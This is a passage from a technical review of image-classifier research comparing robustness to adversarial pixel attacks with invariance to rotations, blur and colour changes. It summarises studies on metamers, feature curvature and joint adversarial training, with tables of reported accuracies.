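*Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2023), first circulated in 2020, tests whether networks could classify transformed images accurately without having invariant features. The researchers trained networks on photographs of 388 people's faces and on ImageNet, transforming the training images of only some categories, then tested them on transformed images of every category. A network whose features are unaffected by blur should recognise a blurred face even if its training photographs of that person were all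 in focus, whereas one that has only learned what certain people's blurred faces look like should fail on blurred faces of the others.

Networks accurately classified transformed images from the categories they had seen transformed, even when the units in the layer before the output showed almost no invariance. As the number of transformed categories grew, the units became more invariant and accuracy on transformed images from the remaining categories rose. Both increases were much larger for blur and similar filters than for 90° and 180° rotations, where accuracy on the remaining categories rose by only a few points. Where invariance did not develop, some units responded mainly to transformed images and others mainly to untransformed ones, with many in between.

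This complicates the finding of Kamath and colleagues that training on larger rotations makes networks less robust to pixel noise. Those networks may recognise rotated objects partly through separate detectors for different angles. If so, robustness could have fallen because the same network had to fit more patterns, not because its features became invariant. Label-based scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

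### How straight a path the features take

When an object moves through a video, each frame gives one set of activations, and the sequence traces a path. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured how sharply such paths bend. If xₜ is the list of activations for frame t, the step between frames is vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

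cₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) )

The score for a video is the average angle. It is 0° for a straight path and 180° for one that keeps doubling back.

The formula also works on raw pixels. Suppose a white dot moves horizontally across a black screen at one pixel per frame. Each step darkens the dot's old pixel and brightens its new one, so the next step darkens the pixel that just brightened. The angle between the two steps is 120°, even though the dot moves in a straight line at constant speed. A feature that recorded the dot's horizontal position would change by the same amount each frame, so its curvature would be 0°.

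A straight path means that the features change predictably, which is closer to equivariance than to invariance. If a network discarded the dot's position, its features would not move, and the curvature would be undefined because a step of length zero has no direction. Curvature also doesn't depend on the length of the steps, so it can be high for features that barely move and is zero for features that move a long way in one direction.

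Harrington and colleagues used 12 short greyscale videos of scenes such as rippling water and a crowded street. Other researchers had already found experimentally that human perception straightens these videos. The table shows each network's curvature near its output. The shift-invariant versions use anti-aliasing, which blurs the features before each reduction in resolution so that a small shift changes them less.

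| Network | Ordinary | Shift-invariant | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | More curved than the pixels | Slightly less curved than the ordinary network, but no straighter than the pixels | Much straighter than the pixels |
| AlexNet | More curved than the pixels | Less curved than the ordinary network | Not significantly straighter than the pixels |

In ResNet-50, adversarial training had a large effect that shift invariance did not reproduce. In AlexNet, adversarial training no longer stood out, and shift invariance visibly helped. Harrington and colleagues suggest that AlexNet is too small to benefit much from adversarial training. The two adversarially trained networks also came from different research groups, so size may not be the only difference between them.

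Straightness does not always increase with robustness either. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened the videos more also had higher accuracy under attack. But VOneNet, a network with fixed filters and random noise modelled on the first stage of the visual cortex, is reportedly more robust than an ordinary convolutional network, and its curvature rose far above that of the pixels. Setting the noise to zero reduced this rise but did not eliminate it. Harrington and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, rather than robustness itself, produces the straightening. Three leading networks for classifying corrupted ImageNet images did not straighten the videos, although two of them also led on images with replaced textures.

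An adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave the true label a steadier probability from one video frame to the next than an ordinary ResNet-50 did, which seems to connect pixel robustness with stability under natural motion. But a network that gave the true label a probability near zero in every frame would also be steady, so the comparison needs networks that are equally accurate and equally confident on these videos.

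### Images that leave the response unchanged

Curvature depends on which videos the researchers choose. Another approach is to search for changes that a network ignores. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this with metamers, different images that produce nearly the same response. They recorded one layer's activations for a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image by gradient steps until its activations matched. Every later layer then matches too, so the network gives both images the same label. People viewed the resulting images and tried to name the object from 16 options. If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognize the object.

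For ordinary networks, people recognised metamers made from early layers but did little better than chance on metamers from the last layers. They did no better on last-layer metamers from self-supervised networks, which learn to produce similar features for different crops of the same picture. Training these networks for invariance to chosen changes therefore did not prevent invariance to other changes that people notice.

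Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in all five vision networks tested, but training on random noise of the same size did not. However, more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks differed as a group from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

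A comparison of two versions of AlexNet shows the same thing more directly. One has VOneNet's filters and noise, and the other reduces aliasing, a change that earlier researchers had proposed for stability under small shifts. The two were equally robust to pixel attacks, and both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet. But people recognised the anti-aliased network's metamers much more often, especially those from its middle layers. The result is also evidence against Singla and colleagues' finding that shift invariance reduces robustness, though it is weak because Feather and colleagues did not measure how shift-invariant the network was.

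Tausani and colleagues instead searched for the largest changes to a reference image that leave a unit's response steady. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, measures the size of a change either in pixels or in the activations of a chosen layer. A generator turns 4,096 numbers into a picture. An evolutionary search, which uses no gradients, produces 50 candidates at a time, keeps those that best combine a large change with a steady response, and varies them for up to 500 rounds.

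They first applied it to 77 output units of a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 (Euclidean) attacks. The references were the synthetic images that excited each unit most. Stretching in pixel space moved the images further than rotation, shifting or rescaling did, but lowered the units' responses much less than the most extreme of those transformations did. It mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching in a middle layer mostly changed texture and colour, and stretching in a deep layer changed pose or the number of objects.

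For the recognition tests, Tausani and colleagues used photographs as references and also made metamers with Feather and colleagues' code. The table shows the share of images that other networks classified correctly from 12 options. Each cell lists the result for ordinary networks first, then for ℓ2-robust ones.

| Network and layer used to make the images | Metamers | Stretched images |
|---|---|---|
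| Ordinary, pixels | 99.9% / 98.9% | 39.7% / 22.4% |
| Ordinary, middle layer | 93.9% / 88.3% | 47.6% / 25.6% |
| Ordinary, late layer | 31.0% / 12.1% | 77.9% / 63.6% |
| ℓ2-robust, pixels | 99.8% / 98.9% | 84.3% / 93.6% |
| ℓ2-robust, middle layer | 99.7% / 98.5% | 72.2% / 85.7% |
| ℓ2-robust, late layer | 99.4% / 99.0% | 72.1% / 88.8% |

The two methods give opposite results for the ordinary network because they use the chosen layer in opposite ways. A metamer must match the photograph at that layer, while a stretched image must differ from the photograph there as much as possible. The generator, trained on natural pictures, also keeps stretched images from turning into noise, whereas metamers have no such restriction.

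The 31.0% and 12.1% may be partly due to the search failing to find metamers that closely matched their targets. In the ordinary network's late layer, the metamers ended up an average distance of 357 from their targets, hardly closer than two photographs of the same category (385). In the robust network, the metamers were 8 from their targets, compared with 239 for two photographs of the same category. Feather and colleagues checked that their own metamers matched well, so this doubt applies only to the repeat.

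When ordinary networks judged the stretched images, the robust network lost its advantage at late layers (72.1% against 77.9%). When people judged, it kept some of its advantage, although their accuracy on its images fell as the stretched layer got deeper. By contrast, when a ResNet-50 was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, other ℓ∞-robust networks recognised its stretched images about equally well at every depth, or better at deeper layers. Tausani and colleagues take this as a sign that its invariances are easier to interpret than those of the ℓ2-robust network. But no people judged these images, and ordinary networks recognised them less well, so the ℓ∞-robust networks may share invariances that people lack.

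### The angle between attacks and rotations

Besides a network's responses, one can compare the changes made to the image. An early abstract from Kamath and colleagues, the one that described rotation invariance as "essentially unchanged" by adversarial training, suggested that this was because the principal components of adversarial perturbations are nearly orthogonal to those of the differences made by small rotations. The first principal component of the perturbations, collected over many images, is the single direction that accounts for the most variation among them. The differences Tx − x, where T is a small rotation, have a first principal component too. Nearly orthogonal means that the angle between these two directions is close to 90°.

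The first component is a meaningful summary of an attack. *On Universalized Adversarial and Invariant Perturbations* (Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam, 2020) builds on a technique that computes a closely related direction, the top singular vector, from attacks on just 64 test images. Kamath and colleagues report that adding this single vector to other images fools the network about as often as adding a universal perturbation found by an established method.

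However, two unrelated directions would also be expected to be nearly orthogonal. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. That is 0.036 for MNIST's 784 pixels, an angle of about 88°, and 0.018 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, about 89°. The measurement can still show that a pixel attack is not mainly a rotation, and therefore that training on attacks does not amount to training on rotated images.

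Orthogonality also can't show that the network handles the two changes independently. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of two pixel values. Changing one pixel is orthogonal to changing the other, yet halving both weights halves the response to each change. Principal components can also hide an overlap. If every perturbation consisted of a large shared pattern plus a small part of that image's own rotation difference, the first component would mostly capture the shared pattern.

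Orthogonality can even be a result of invariance. If small rotations leave the loss unchanged, its gradient is at right angles to them, as in Xie and colleagues' analysis of colour changes. An attack that follows the gradient is then orthogonal to the rotation too, whether the classifier is robust or fragile. (PGD in the ℓ∞ norm uses only the gradient's signs, so for that attack the angle need not be exactly 90°.)

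*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) identified a set of directions in which the boundary between labels curves strongly. Adversarial perturbations had a large component in these directions, with a projection of 0.64 for LeNet and 0.60 for another convolutional network. The differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which approximate the effect of a very small shift, had no important component there. The paper attributes this to the network having to tolerate small geometric changes, so training may produce the separation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) similarly found that adversarial perturbations mostly lie outside the directions in which the training images vary most, but it did not compare them with rotations.

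The abstract of Kamath and colleagues' February 2020 preprint no longer mentions orthogonality and instead reports a loss of rotation invariance. If that loss is real, orthogonality between the two kinds of change cannot explain it, because orthogonality is a reason to expect no effect.

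## Experiments that train for both properties at once

A network trained for only one property may not acquire the other even if the two are compatible, so training for both at once is a better test of whether they conflict. If a single network matched the best specialised networks on both properties, that would show that the two need not conflict. If it fell short, the cause could be a conflict, but also a poor training method, too small a network or too little data. In experiments so far, joint training has produced networks with a good deal of both properties, usually with some drop in performance. Better training methods have reduced that drop without any change to the network or the data.

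### Training on two attacks

Tramèr and Boneh followed their impossibility theorem with experiments on real images, using two attacks. The first was PGD noise, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 (half the usual limit) on CIFAR-10. The second was the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30° and a shift of up to 3 pixels. They applied both attacks to every training image. Their "max" method trains only on the attacked version with the higher loss, while their "avg" method trains on both versions and averages the losses.

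The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. In the "either" columns, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks, each applied separately. The last row shows the best possible scores for a network that does as well against each attack as the network trained on that attack alone.

| Training | MNIST, average of the two attacks | MNIST, either attack | CIFAR-10, average of the two attacks | CIFAR-10, either attack |
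|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise only | 45.8% | 0.2% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift only | 47.3% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 87.3% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 87.6% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 65.7% |
| No cost to combining | 93.0% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

Networks trained against one attack fail almost completely against the other, but jointly trained networks resist both. Combining the two with "max" training lowers accuracy under attack by 7.6 points on MNIST and 5.3 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accuracy under the worst rotation and shift drops from 94.6% to 85.6%, but accuracy under noise drops only from 91.4% to 89.6%.

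Combining two kinds of pixel noise in training lowers accuracy about as much as combining noise and rotation. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, and it scored 61.1% against either attack, 5.1 points below the best possible 66.2%.

The two attacks also tend to succeed on the same images. If the "max" network's failures on MNIST had been independent, about 77% of digits would have withstood both attacks, but 83.8% did. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly under any attack.

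A network that resists each attack separately may not resist a mixture of them. When the attacker could combine a smaller rotation and shift with weaker noise, the accuracy of the "max" networks fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy by only about three points.

### Training for one property after the other

A simpler approach is to train for one property and then the other. Kamath and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, alongside several forms of joint training. "Rotated images" are images rotated randomly by up to 180° in either direction, and the attack uses ε = 8/255.

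| Training | Under PGD | Clean | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05% | 92.89% | 33.99% |
| Rotated images | 0.00% | 85.00% | 83.78% |
| PGD | 44.88% | 80.08% | 33.07% |
| PGD, then rotated images | 0.00% | 85.46% | 83.99% |
| Rotated images, then PGD | 45.80% | 81.03% | 33.19% |
| PGD on rotated images | 32.79% | 54.60% | 53.69% |
| Curriculum | 36.01% | 64.96% | 61.41% |
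| Rotated images, then curriculum | 37.16% | 66.58% | 63.04% |

When a network is trained for the two properties in sequence, the second stage erases what it learned in the first. A network trained with PGD and then on rotated images ends up almost exactly where it would have been without the PGD training, and the reverse order fails in the same way. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the second stage contains no examples of the first kind of change, so its loss doesn't penalize the network for forgetting how to handle them.

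Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, analyse how far the weights can safely move in the second stage. Let R be the average of the losses under the two attacks, and let the second stage move the weights by a distance D. The change in R is then at most about

−‖∇R‖ · D · cos ψ + ½ λ D²

Here ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the second attack's loss, and λ is the greatest curvature of R. The first term is the benefit of moving in a helpful direction, and the second is the possible harm from curvature. The benefit is guaranteed to outweigh the harm only when D is below 2‖∇R‖ cos ψ / λ. If resisting the two attacks requires very different weights, ψ is close to 90° and this limit is small.

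This is a local approximation, and a low average loss does not rule out forgetting. In Kamath and colleagues' table, training on rotated images after PGD training raises the average of the PGD and rotation accuracies from 39% to 42%, even though accuracy under PGD attack falls to zero.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network for three epochs (passes through the training data) on one attack at a time, including fog, texture and colour attacks. Training on pixel noise improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced robustness to pixel noise. The network was already robust to pixel noise before fine-tuning, which may explain some of this asymmetry. To address the problem, they switch attacks at every training step, favouring those that have recently brought the largest overall improvement. They report better overall robustness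 than earlier methods, with little computation.

### Raising the difficulty gradually

The curriculum in the table trains on both changes at once but starts with easier versions of them. The best run went as follows:

1. Train a network on rotated images in the ordinary way. This is the warm start.
2. Rotate each training image by a random angle of up to 120° in either direction.
3. Attack the rotated image using PGD with ε = 2/255, and train on the result.
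4. At epoch 75, when the learning rate (the size of each weight update) drops, widen the range to 150° and raise ε to 4/255.
5. At the next drop, at epoch 90, widen the range to 180° and raise ε to 8/255.

This raised accuracy by 4.4 points under PGD, 12.0 on clean images and 9.4 on rotated images, compared with using the full range and the full ε from the beginning. The network design and the photographs were the same, so at least that much of the earlier shortfall came from the training method rather than a conflict between the properties.

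Most of the gain on clean and rotated images comes from starting with weak noise (a small ε). Without a warm start, raising ε while using rotations of up to 180° throughout gave 62.17% accuracy on clean images and 61.07% on rotated ones. Widening the rotations while keeping ε at 8/255 gave 58.08% and 55.54%.

The best run is 7.7 points less accurate than PGD training under attack and 20.7 points less accurate than rotation training after rotation. Much of both gaps comes from lower accuracy in general. The curriculum network keeps 56% of its clean accuracy under PGD, the same share as the network trained only with PGD, and 95% after rotation, although measuring accuracy this way makes a less accurate network look better. Compared with ordinary training, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 12.8 points and rotation training lowers it by 7.9. If the two losses added up, clean accuracy would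 be about 72%, but combined training falls roughly 6 points below that.

On CIFAR-10, PGD training alone left accuracy on rotated images almost unchanged. Kamath and colleagues' claim that it steadily reduces invariance there depends on measuring the rate of invariance instead of accuracy. Adding rotated images to PGD training lowers robust accuracy from 44.88% to 32.79%, but clean accuracy falls by even more, and the share of clean accuracy kept under attack rises from 56% to 60%.

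### Penalties and weights

A network's training loss can also reward invariance directly. Yang and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the network's output on a transformed image x′ moves away from its output on the original x:

L(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x))

Here f gives the probability of each class, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main version, x′ is the most harmful of ten random combinations of rotation and shift. They trained a ResNet-32 and tested it with the same 775-point grid search that Engstrom and colleagues used.

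| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst transformation | SVHN, clean | SVHN, worst transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random transformations | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Worst of ten | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

The penalty removes more than a fifth of the remaining errors on each dataset. It also did better than a network with built-in rotation equivariance, which reached 71.64% accuracy under the worst transformation after training on randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images. Yang and colleagues chose λ using accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the method's results, but they report that a wide range of values worked.

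These experiments show that training on the worst transformations without the penalty leaves a network well short of the invariance it could have. They did not include pixel noise, so they do not show that one network can have both properties. TRADES uses the same kind of penalty against pixel noise, so one loss could cover both. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) adds a single loss for rotation, random noise and hidden points when training networks that classify 3D point clouds. The loss worked as intended on the changes used in training, but the parallel is only partial because random noise is much easier to resist than an attack.

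With several attacks in one loss, the weight on each also matters. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, trained on clean images, PGD noise, small local warps, and global changes such as rotation and shift. Their method recalculates the weights during training to keep any one loss from dominating. With strong PGD noise in training (ε = 16/255) on CIFAR-10, it can be compared with equal weights:

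| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.39% | 71.68% |
| Pixel noise | 64.11% | 63.28% |
| Local warps | 82.45% | 81.01% |
| Rotation, shift and similar | 51.36% | 59.69% |

The scores under attack are averages over several attack strengths. Adjusting the weights raised the score by 15 points on clean images and by eight on rotation and shift, but lowered pixel robustness by about one point.

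The rotation scores should be read with caution because Sun and colleagues searched for harmful transformations with gradients, which may have missed the worst ones. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 57.28% accuracy on this test, far more than Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary network did under the grid search, although the two tests used different transformation ranges. The 15-point difference in clean accuracy does not depend on the gradient search.

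### Joint training with contrast and colour

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to resist combinations of pixel noise, rotations of up to 10°, and changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. Their attack applies the changes one after another, adjusts the strength of each by gradient steps, and searches for the most harmful order. Joint training from scratch was unstable, so they started from networks that already resisted pixel noise. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-50.

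| Training | Clean | All five transformations | Five transformations and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Joint | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

PGD training halves accuracy under the combined transformations. Joint training more than reverses that loss but lowers clean accuracy by another five points. The test in the last column is severe because it applies all six transformations to the same image.

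Joint training seems to reduce pixel robustness somewhat. On ImageNet, an attack that changed the contrast and then added noise fooled the jointly trained network on 64.2% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 58.2% for the PGD-trained one. When the attack changed the hue first instead, it fooled the jointly trained network less often, at 60.9% against 72.3%. Hsiung and colleagues also say their results suggest a trade-off.

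### Noise shaped to each kind of change

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, used one method against both pixel attacks and transformations. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and recorded how a given change to the images, such as a rotation, altered the activations in its second convolutional layer. They then calculated the covariance of those differences, which describes how the activations tend to change together.

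Next they added random Gaussian noise with the same covariance to that layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers on unaltered images. The noise is strongest in the directions in which the change moves the activations, so the later layers learn to ignore those directions. Unstructured noise, by comparison, is equally strong in every direction.

| Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | Structured noise | Unstructured noise | No noise |
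|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.16 | 35% | 9% | 0% |
| Rotation | 63% | 30% | 28% |
| Contrast change | 49% | 16% | 23% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% |

Elastic distortion, which warps the image unevenly, is the exception. Accuracy on these distorted images was already fairly high without noise, so there was less to gain.

Each row in the first column uses noise derived from that row's own change, so the column does not describe one network with several kinds of robustness. The benefits mostly do not carry over from one change to another. Noise derived from one type of pixel attack helped against other pixel attacks, but noise derived from rotation gave little protection against anything else, including pixel attacks. If resisting noise and ignoring rotation required the network to disregard the same directions, either kind of structured noise should have provided both.

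The best noise strength also depended on the test, with strong noise working best against PGD and weaker noise against most transformations. Clean accuracy fell as the noise grew stronger. Preble and colleagues suggest deriving the noise from a mixture of changes, which would be closer to joint training, but they did not test this. Ordinary adversarial training still does better against pixel attacks, with 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 compared with 57% for structured noise.

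### Limited capacity, limited data or a real conflict

Joint training might fall short because the networks are too small. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) argues that, with enough capacity, the goals of robustness and clean accuracy can align if the ideal boundary between classes is at least ε away from the data. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that larger networks tend to be more robust across attack strengths, but describes the gains as limited and the computation required as heavy.

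The joint experiments provide little evidence that model capacity is the main limit. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so they were large enough to fit it. Hsiung and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with WideResNet-34, which took almost twice as long to train as the ResNet-50. Clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and accuracy under the combined attacks hardly changed.

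Perfect training accuracy with much lower test accuracy suggests too little training data. Tramèr and Boneh propose that the networks may memorise more because they fail to find features that withstand both attacks. Such features might not exist, or 50,000 photographs might be too few to learn them from.

At least part of the accuracy lost in joint training on CIFAR-10 is avoidable. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their rotations and shifts leave black pixels at the edges of the image. A program could check for these pixels, then pass the image to the rotation-trained network if it found them and to the noise-trained network otherwise. Its average accuracy over the two attacks would be about 76.8%, the best possible score in their table, while joint training reached 73.0%. The trick depends on a flaw in the test and might not work as well against an attacker who can choose either attack for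 each image, but it proves that the 3.8-point gap is not due to a necessary conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

*Generalist++* (2025) combines what separately trained networks have learned. This raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48%, and its accuracy under ℓ∞ and Euclidean attacks by about one percentage point each. The results cover only pixel noise, not rotation or contrast.

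A direct test would keep the joint training method fixed and increase the training data, then the network size, to see whether the gap to the specialised networks closes. If the gap levelled off well above zero, a real conflict between the two properties would be more likely, though a better training method might still narrow the gap, as the curriculum did.
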